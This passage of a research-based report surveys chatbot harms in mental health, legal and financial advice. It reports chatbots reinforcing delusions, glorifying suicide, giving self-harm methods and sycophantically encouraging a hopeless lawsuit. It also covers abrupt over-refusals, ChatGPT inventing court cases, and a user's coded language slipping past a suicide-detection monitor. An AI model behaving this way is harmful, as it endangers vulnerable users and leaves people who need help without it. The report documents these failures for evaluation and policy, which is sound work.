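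This probably happens partly because a language model's earlier replies shape its next one. After a hundred messages in which the chatbot has played a loving partner or a fellow discoverer, it is more likely to stay in that role than to suddenly express doubt, even if the developer has trained it to.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logs from 18 of the same users. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, and gave each one to other models up to one of the user's messages. Another language model judged the reply. The researchers then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next message in the original log. The test therefore measures how a model behaves once a conversation has gone wrong, which a better model might have prevented.

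When the researchers put 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before these stretches of conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about as much, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had behaved in these ways earlier in the conversation. Length therefore seems to matter in itself, and the chatbot's imitation of its own past replies cannot be the whole explanation.

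Morrin and colleagues argue that most safety tests miss this because they score one reply, or the last of a few, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. They also point out that a user can deteriorate without the chatbot writing anything plainly unsafe, for example by losing sleep and withdrawing from other people to keep talking. A transcript may not show this, because two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the psychiatric patients at highest risk say the least.

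### Crisis messages that lead to no human help

OpenAI, in the Raine case, and Google, in the Gemini case, both replied that the chatbot had repeatedly referred the user to sources of help. But a referral leaves the hardest step to the person in crisis. They may be afraid of what will happen if they call, or feel that they are already talking to someone who understands. If they don't call, the conversation can carry on as before.

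Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by members of the team that studied the chat logs, recommends that chatbots "effectively transfer" users in crisis to appropriate resources. This demands more than displaying a phone number, because someone would have to check whether the person had reached help.

Ending the conversation is not obviously safer. Many models refuse abruptly when suicide comes up, which Morrin and colleagues compare to a therapist walking out when the session becomes difficult. In psychotherapy, imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and research on crisis lines suggests that a lost connection can interrupt a caller's recovery. Morrin and colleagues accept that none of this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful. Still, it is a reason not to count every refusal as a success, as a simple safety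 test might.

### Psychiatric emergencies in a single message

Chatbots perform much better when someone states all the facts at once. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested this in March and April 2026. They wrote 112 case descriptions with the help of GPT-5.4, covering problems such as suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and drug withdrawal, and a psychiatrist checked each one. Each case had one of four urgency levels, from routine care to immediate assessment. A language model turned the cases into messages from the patient or a relative, and 15 chatbots chose an urgency level for each.

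The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%, a wide range because the same cases and chatbots recur throughout the data. The chatbots' explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly but gave the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence as the reason for rating the case less urgent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 answers.

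Most of the chatbots' mistakes were to rate a case as too urgent (763 of 786 wrong answers). They chose the correct level for only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. Clinicians also found the middle levels hard, and two clinicians agreed on a case only 63% of the time on average. But even among the cases on which clinicians largely agreed, the chatbots did worst on those that needed an assessment within a week.

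The 5.5% rate is far below the one in the disputed study of ChatGPT Health, but the cases and products were different. The messages in this study were also unusually informative, with a median length of 564 words and every fact needed for the decision. The Oxford trial found that real people leave things out when they describe physical illness, and someone in a manic or paranoid state may not think anything is wrong. Three of the study's authors work for Microsoft, two as employees and one as a contractor. Microsoft sells a health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings, while the UK AI Security Institute funded the study itself.

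### Companion chatbots in a simulated crisis

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested chatbots over whole conversations. The researchers work at Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They used a language model to simulate six people in distress, including a teenage boy, a teenage girl and an elderly widow. The simulated person had suicidal thoughts in half of the conversations and an explicit plan in the other half. The researchers ran 960 20-turn conversations on the public versions of the products between May and July 2026.

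GPT-5.4 then checked the chatbots' replies for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, including giving instructions, glorifying suicide and discouraging contact with other people. The table shows how often it found at least five instances in one conversation. Three of the rows are for characters on Character.AI, where users can create their own.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
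|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The researchers chose the "Bully Cheerleader" to represent a hostile character, so its score is unsurprising. The result for the "Therapist" is more worrying, because a person in crisis might well choose it. Even the two safest chatbots produced something harmful in nearly half of their conversations.

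When the simulated person had a plan, the companion apps more often glorified suicide, encouraged the next step and gave methods. GPT-5.5 improved at this stage, and its rate on the table's measure fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. The rate for Grok, the general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, rose from 65% to 100%. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, which shows that a chatbot can notice a crisis and still respond badly. Companion apps often listened without judging, but they rarely referred the person to crisis help (5.4%, against 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots).

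The exact percentages depend on a single automated judge, GPT-5.4. Six outside experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly, and it may have rated GPT-5.5, a model from the same company, more leniently. The simulated people also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, sometimes in Singlish, which some products could handle less well than others. These problems could change the order of products ranked next to each other in the table, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Character.AI and Claude.

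The study shows that the risk depends on the product as well as the underlying technology, and that general-purpose chatbots are not necessarily safe. We can't tell from it why the companion apps did so badly. Their makers may have trained them to stay in character, or may have added fewer safeguards.

### Twenty thousand conversations with a therapy bot

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined real users of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Ash's two layers of protection are the model that talks to the user and a separate program that checks for signs of suicide or self-injury.

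The team sampled 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-injury. The monitoring program had already flagged 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They found a real risk in 80 of the conversations the program had missed. In 77 of the 80, the conversational model had still given the user crisis resources, usually 988, the American crisis line. The other three conversations all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

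The team reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800. That rate is a little too low, because clinicians judged that at least 264 of the 800 conversations contained no such risk. The search could also find only conversations that the language model had flagged. To check for missed cases, clinicians read another 600 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing how the model had labelled them. Six involved suicide or self-injury, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. Six cases are too few to show that it nearly always does so. Even if Ash failed in 39% of such cases, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of giving crisis resources in all six.

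People do not always express risk in words that a program can recognise. One Ash user had invented a code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and colours for their intensity. When the user later wrote only in the code, the monitoring program did not react.

Another conversation shows why success is hard to define. Ash talked a user out of self-injury without mentioning a crisis line, and the study counted this as a failure, as its rule required. The user left feedback saying the urge had gone away after the conversation. It is easy to count how often a chatbot gives out a crisis line number, but the study could not show how many of the users who received one called it, or whether they were safer afterwards.

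The researchers also compared Ash with six general-purpose models on existing tests. In one, which covered self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, Ash gave potentially harmful answers 6.2% of the time, against 18.0% to 52.0% for the others. Ash's caution may explain some of this difference. In a set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash directly answered those that clinicians considered least risky only about 5% of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 always did. A bereaved relative or a student with a factual question would get little help from Ash. The general-purpose models also lacked the extra safeguards that their makers add to consumer products, so the comparison does not show how Ash would perform against ChatGPT as people use it.

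### The quality of the wider research

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases and found 119 relevant articles among 3,137. A scoping review describes what researchers have studied and how, without combining their results into an estimate of how much harm occurs.

The largest group, with 36 articles, concerned emotional dependence on chatbots. People whose chatbot use was compulsive or dependent tended to have more symptoms of poor mental health. Heavy use may make people ill, ill and lonely people may turn to chatbots, or both. Another 29 articles examined chatbots as mental health support, and those that used written cases found that the replies often fell short of clinical standards. Fifteen articles dealt with people relying on chatbots to think for them, which was associated with poorer academic performance.

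Much of the rest, thirty-two articles, discussed possible harms without collecting data. Only seven dealt with what the press calls "AI psychosis", and the reviewers describe work in this area as largely hypothetical. They treat press reports and untested lawsuits as reason for concern, but not as representative of users or as proof that chatbots caused harm. No outsider has verified the system that produces OpenAI's own figures on users in distress.

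The published evidence that chatbots sometimes respond dangerously is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many people they harm. The small number of articles does not mean that the harm is rare, because delusions connected with chatbots came to wide attention only in 2025, and researchers need time and access to data, most of which belongs to the companies.

### What developers have changed

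In August 2025, the month Raine's parents sued, OpenAI described plans to make ChatGPT more empathetic, to direct users to real-world help, and to send some conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed likely to cause physical harm. The next month it introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress. The teenager doesn't have to call anyone for the alert to be sent, but it works only in families that have linked their accounts. Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18.

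OpenAI also changed how it tests its models. Morrin and colleagues describe an evaluation OpenAI published in October 2025, which used conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations got longer, while the October version remained more stable. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from conversations of about 15 turns, but it gave only overall scores, so readers can't tell whether its models got worse as the conversations went on.

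The study of replayed chat logs offers an outside check, although OpenAI and Google helped fund it. Moore and colleagues found a large improvement in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o produced delusional content in about half of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of its replies and was much more likely to discourage harm than GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o's predecessor.

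Progress has not been steady, however. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, which produced delusional content in 32.3% of its replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or made other claims about its relationship with the user roughly twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). Weilnhammer and colleagues compared newer and older versions of four models and found only small changes in how often they recognised psychiatric emergencies, some for the better and one for the worse. The older models already recognised most of the emergencies, so there was less room for improvement.

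Real products may also do worse than these tests suggest. When the researchers replayed the logs to GPT-4o, it produced much less delusional content than the chatbots had in the original conversations, even though most of those conversations were with GPT-4o. One reason is that the researchers had picked the worst stretches, and a second attempt would usually be milder. But the test also left out features such as memory, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to the next and could let a delusion persist into a new one.

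Users of companion apps have benefited least, judging by crises simulated in mid-2026, well after Character.AI announced its restrictions. Those restrictions protect teenagers only if the company can tell they are under 18, and they do not help suicidal adults.

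## What goes wrong when people rely on chatbots for legal help?

Courts have documented chatbot errors more thoroughly than hospitals or helplines have. A lawyer who relies on an earlier judgment must cite it, the other side has a strong incentive to check the citation, and the judge's ruling on what happened is usually public. As a result, we know much more about invented court cases than about bad advice that never reaches a judge, such as when a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that they have no defence to eviction and they move out.

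### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous example, a man sued an airline over a personal injury. His lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. According to the law firm Steptoe, he would not have punished them if they had admitted the mistake at once. Castel's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* also mentions that the airline's lawyers listed three of the fake cases as authorities in their own brief before catching and correcting the error.

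Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. On 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States. The legal data company Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026.

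These numbers don't measure how often legal filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many people use AI to write them. Some of the growth may also come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. As Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors that nobody noticed and many that people did notice. Charlotin told Michigan Public (2025) that he suspects there are "many, many, many more", because courts and parties find the subject embarrassing. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his tracker reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026.

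Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the American lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, and said an early admission might have led to a lighter penalty. That month, an Ontario lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. Law Times (2026) cites an expert who said this was the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. People who represent themselves have no law licence at risk, but courts can dismiss their cases. In one of the earliest entries in the database, a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs.

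### One case from prompt to sanction

In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained invented police testimony and witnesses who did not exist, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The invented material included statements that the gunman had worn dark pants and a white shirt.

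In August 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court ordered Aarons to explain himself. The next month it held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. He said he had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could hallucinate. Unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, who had asked ChatGPT to find cases for them, Aarons had supplied the documents himself, but the summary was still false.

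Aarons received the fine, but Sandoval had to start again with a public defender, and his appeal was still pending in September. He was in prison and had little chance of checking what his lawyer filed. False citations can do more than delay a client's case. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended one case after a lawyer filed false citations generated by AI. In October the judge ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

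The New Mexico court could establish that the testimony was false because an official record of the trial existed. When a chatbot advises someone about their symptoms or savings, there is no such record to check the advice against and no opponent looking for mistakes in it. Most legal advice also lacks these checks, because it concerns letters, contracts and decisions that no court will ever examine.

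### The accuracy of legal research tools

Legal publishers tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches real judgments and statutes before the model answers. One publisher, LexisNexis, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three specialised legal products with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The third product, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database.

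Chatbots that search real documents can still give wrong answers because a judgment that looks relevant may come from the wrong state, or a higher court may have overruled it. Lexis+ AI, for example, answered a question about abortion with a legal standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022.

These error rates are out of date, since the models behind such products have changed several times. But in April 2026 another federal appeals court warned that the risk of errors remains even with products from trusted legal publishers. The lawyer in that case had used CoCounsel, a tool sold by Westlaw's owner.

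More recent tests have looked at the quality of the argument. In 2026 the legal AI company Harvey tested models on writing briefs, using real court records. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Anyone can use a free online tool to check whether a case exists, but Hicks writes that catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case. As citation checks become routine, the remaining errors are therefore likely to be the ones that people without lawyers are least able to spot.

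### Legal advice with facts missing

Chatbots once tended to avoid giving legal advice. When someone asked whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counted as resigning, a 2023 version of ChatGPT began by saying it was not a lawyer. GPT-5.5 assumed the person lived in California and said their employer might very likely treat the shouting as an immediate resignation.

For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) collected 65 court decisions about unlicensed people who had given legal help in matters such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. They rewrote each client's situation as a message to a chatbot, added follow-up requests for documents and advice, and sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of the 26,910 replies, 58.4% did something that the courts reserve for lawyers, usually applying the law to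 the person's own situation. Newer models did this more often and were less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer.

Company policy seems to explain part of the trend. In its published principles from 2023, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave far more legal advice than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it, although the two models also differ in other ways.

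The 58.4% figure counts good advice as well as bad, so it doesn't measure harm. To judge quality, the researchers asked four attorneys to each review ten conversations in their own field. The attorneys worried less about invented cases than about chatbots that failed to ask for essential facts and then encouraged people to rely on the answer. In immigration cases, some of the suggested steps would have made a person more visible to officials trying to deport them. Forty conversations are too few to give an error rate, and the attorneys did not compare the advice with what these people would have found elsewhere.

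Users make the problem worse by leaving out important facts, as they did in the Oxford medical trial. *LexPilot* (2026) describes a small experiment in which 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then asked for advice on it from memory. Those without legal training mentioned 68.1% of the key facts, compared with 86.6% for law students, although their messages were nearly as long. A tenant, for example, may describe the landlord's rudeness at length but forget to give the date on the eviction notice.

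Standard tests of legal AI miss this difficulty because lawyers have prepared the questions, as Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. Medical exams have a similar problem. When Lou and Shin added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from one such legal test, the models' accuracy generally fell. This experiment is less convincing than their argument about the tests, because they used three small and fairly old OpenAI models and put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word, which made the questions harder to read than most real messages.

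Few users seem to catch the errors themselves. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts by people who had used AI for real legal problems, and suggests that most acted on the advice without verifying it. People who post about their legal problems on Reddit may differ from other users. In the JUSTICE survey, few chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, but people can consult a website or a friend without checking whether the chatbot was right.

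### MyCity and DoNotPay

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 journalists at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found that it was telling businesses that illegal practices were allowed. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

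Business owners had more reason to trust this chatbot than most others because it was offered by the government that enforces the rules. Workers and tenants were most at risk from its errors, although they had never used it and would not have known why they were losing money. No judge or opposing lawyer was reading the answers, so the errors came to light only because journalists tested the chatbot.

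DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, and the final order of February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performed like a lawyer.

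Because the FTC's case was about advertising, the agency did not have to show that any particular customer had received bad advice, which made the case easier to bring. But an order of this kind does little about a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice while its maker warns users to consult a professional.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois. The dispute began with Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the insurer. According to Nippon's account, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, she later wanted to reopen the case and turned to ChatGPT after her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final.

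After a court rejected her attempt to reopen the case in February 2025, she allegedly used ChatGPT to draft a new complaint and 44 further filings. Several of these documents cited cases that did not exist, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Insurance Sues OpenAI for Practicing Law Without a License* (2026).

Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement contract and abusing the legal process, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Nippon wants $300,000 for its losses and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Escher and colleagues quote the company's argument that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool", and so cannot practise law.

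If Nippon is right about the facts, Dela Torre got a correct but unwelcome answer from a lawyer and a more welcome one from a chatbot, as one would expect from a sycophantic model. But Nippon is her opponent and has an interest in making her claim look hopeless. It is also odd for an insurer to rely on a licensing rule meant mainly to protect clients from incompetent advisers. The suit asks for nothing on behalf of Dela Torre, who may have spent a year on filings that could not succeed.

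### Whether chatbots help people without a lawyer

Most people who bring legal problems to a chatbot would not otherwise have a lawyer. In the United States, about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases that reach state courts each year involve at least one side without a lawyer, according to Lou and Shin. Since 2017, New York has guaranteed lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction, but up to half still come to court without one, a legal aid attorney said in remarks reported by The Decoder.

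Many people who represent themselves already use AI. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits (excluding debt collection cases) filed in two California counties in 2026, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), the largest study of what happens to such cases, covers about 2.8 million federal civil filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of them before ChatGPT's release and 16.94% afterwards, and by the last quarter of the data their share was above 22%. The number of cases brought by lawyers fell only slightly, so there is little sign that people were replacing their lawyers with chatbots.

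Cohen-Sasson then looked for complaints that read as if AI had written them, using three features, including unusually even sentence lengths. In the main comparison, these complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest. Among the few cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won three out of 47 with AI-like complaints and 28 out of 333 with the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

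This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. A chatbot makes it cheaper to sue, so it may bring in people with weak claims, including some whom a lawyer has turned away. Almost 80% of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before. Some of the other complaints probably had help from AI too, which makes the two groups harder to compare. And because many recent cases are still open, the results over-represent cases that ended quickly, as dismissed cases tend to.

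Other evidence is more favourable. AI Directory describes a study of the federal courts that found no increase in dismissals and no sign that cases were taking longer, although the paperwork in each case had grown. One judge quoted in The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* said she could often follow people's arguments better when AI had helped write them. The same article reports that Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California ran 1,600 court documents through a commercial AI detector, which flagged 1% from 2023 and 18% from 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not include legal texts. Detection errors could affect any study that has to guess who used AI.

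If more people sue and their chance of winning stays about the same, more people win, as Cohen-Sasson points out. Others at least get a hearing. But defendants have to pay to answer the additional claims, and other litigants may wait longer for a judge. It is also unclear how much the poorest people benefit. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release.

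All of these studies count court cases, but chatbots may do most of their good before anyone files one. The data leave out tenants who get a deposit back with a well-written letter, as well as people who give up a valid claim because a chatbot got the deadline wrong. A trial could measure both outcomes by randomly giving some people with real disputes access to a chatbot and following everyone until their disputes end.

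## What goes wrong when people rely on chatbots about money?

A wrong answer about money is easier to put right when it comes from a company's own chatbot than from a general-purpose one. Banks, insurers and airlines use chatbots to answer questions about their own products, and a customer who gets a wrong answer can complain to the company or sue it. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to save, borrow or pay tax may lose just as much from a mistake, but in the UK they have little or no formal route to compensation.

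### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt, who needed to fly from Vancouver, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page on the airline's site, which ruled out claims made after the journey.

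Moffatt bought a flight each way and applied for the refund on 17 November. In February an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, without a lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

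Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to trust one part of a company's site more than another.

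Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. The two ticket prices in the ruling add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used, so the award seems to have been slightly too low.

In a legal commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision incremental, because earlier law had dealt with people's liability for pre-programmed automated tools. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving no information about the chatbot and relying on contract terms it did not produce. A company with a clear disclaimer in its contract might do better. The case is also weak evidence about language models, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the reasoning should apply to newer chatbots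 too, because customers cannot be expected to know what kind of software is answering them.

Some customers of American banks have also been unable to get past the chatbot. A 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described complaints from people who got stuck in loops of unhelpful replies when they wanted to dispute a charge or speak to a person. In August 2024 the bureau announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a human by pressing a single button. It had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025, and the bureau's new leaders halted much of its work and tried to dismiss most of its staff.

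### Tests of general-purpose chatbots

In September 2025, experts at Which?, a British consumer organisation, marked six AI tools' answers to 40 common questions on four subjects, including money. According to TechRound, overall scores ranged from 71% for Perplexity, an AI search tool, to 55% for Meta AI, with ChatGPT at 64%.

In tests reported in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, researchers included a deliberate mistake in one money question by asking chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance. An ISA, or individual savings account, lets UK residents save or invest without paying tax on the returns, and the annual limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake and advised on investing the full £25,000. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. When the researchers asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high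 fees, alongside the tax authority's free tool. Laughlin also notes that the chatbots seldom advised people with legal or financial questions to consult a professional.

A newer test by Which? covered only money. In 2026 its researchers put 15 questions, chosen from popular web searches, to the free versions of five tools. Specialists in pensions, savings and other fields gave each answer up to 20 marks on each of five criteria. The table shows the average overall marks and the average marks for two of the criteria.

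| Tool | Accuracy | Ethical responsibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 61% | 60% | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 58% | 54% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 47% | 60% |

An answer could lose marks for a minor slip, so an accuracy score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. The tools did best on questions with stable answers that are easy to find online, such as how much the state pension is worth, and worse when the facts had changed. When asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist and Copilot gave inaccurate rates. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews also gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

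The tools were fairly good at asking for missing information. When the researchers asked how much they could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about both salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only about salary. But a tool can also wrongly assume a missing detail instead of asking for it. When the researchers asked about travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions without mentioning that they were in the UK, ChatGPT and Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years.

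Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative, and OpenAI said it got different results when it tested ChatGPT with web search turned on. Josh Wilson, who ran the test, accepts that it is only a snapshot. In Rowe's accompanying podcast, *Can AI replace financial advice?*, he argues that even if only one user in 10 or 20 got answers like these, the scope for harm would be enormous. His argument is a good reason to take the errors seriously, but it isn't evidence of how common they are.

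The ranking of the tools deserves little weight. Perplexity came top in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but the questions and marking criteria had changed, so it may not have got worse. The published scores also include no comparison with people who search the web themselves or ask a friend. Which? sells its own money guidance and so has some interest in showing that chatbots do badly, though anyone can check its examples of outdated tax rates and services that no longer exist.

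### What a wrong ISA allowance costs

Suppose a 40% taxpayer believes the £25,000 figure and puts that much into cash ISAs paying 4% interest, using two providers because a single one should refuse anything above £20,000. The extra £5,000 earns £200 in a year, which the ISA exemption does not cover. A 40% taxpayer can normally earn £500 of interest outside an ISA tax-free. If this saver has already used that allowance, they owe £80 in tax (40% of £200) and have to sort out the breach with the tax authority. A 20% taxpayer with little other interest would owe nothing, because their allowance is £1,000.

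A mistake in the other direction would be harder to notice. If a chatbot gave the limit as £15,000, the same saver might leave £5,000 in an ordinary account and pay the same £80. The tax authority would have no reason to write to them, and unused ISA allowance does not carry over to the next year.

Other errors in the tests could cost far more. Someone who had heart treatment a year ago might read that insurers look back at most 180 days and decide not to mention the treatment. They would save a little on the premium and notice nothing wrong unless they fell ill abroad, when the insurer could refuse to pay the hospital bill.

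### Why there are few proven losses

Very few public cases show that someone lost money by following a general-purpose chatbot's advice. No database collects such cases, as one does for court cases invented by chatbots. US state attorneys general have made allegations about poor tax advice, but these remain unproven.

Few people would pursue, or even notice, a loss of £80. Someone who saves too little for retirement because of a chatbot's answer may not discover the shortfall until decades later, long after the conversation has gone. Investment returns are a poor guide to the quality of the advice, because sensible investments can lose money and reckless ones can do well. People may also have read articles or talked to relatives before deciding, which makes it hard to tell how the chatbot affected their decision.

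Moffatt had none of these difficulties. The loss was the difference between two known fares, it became clear within months, and a screenshot showed exactly what the chatbot had written. The airline also had to refund the tribunal's C$125 in fees.

The lack of proven cases is therefore poor evidence that chatbots' financial advice is safe, though it also doesn't show that large losses are going unnoticed. Few of the American adults in Verasight's survey had made a specific investment on AI's advice, which limits the damage bad tips can have done so far.

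### The gap in financial regulation

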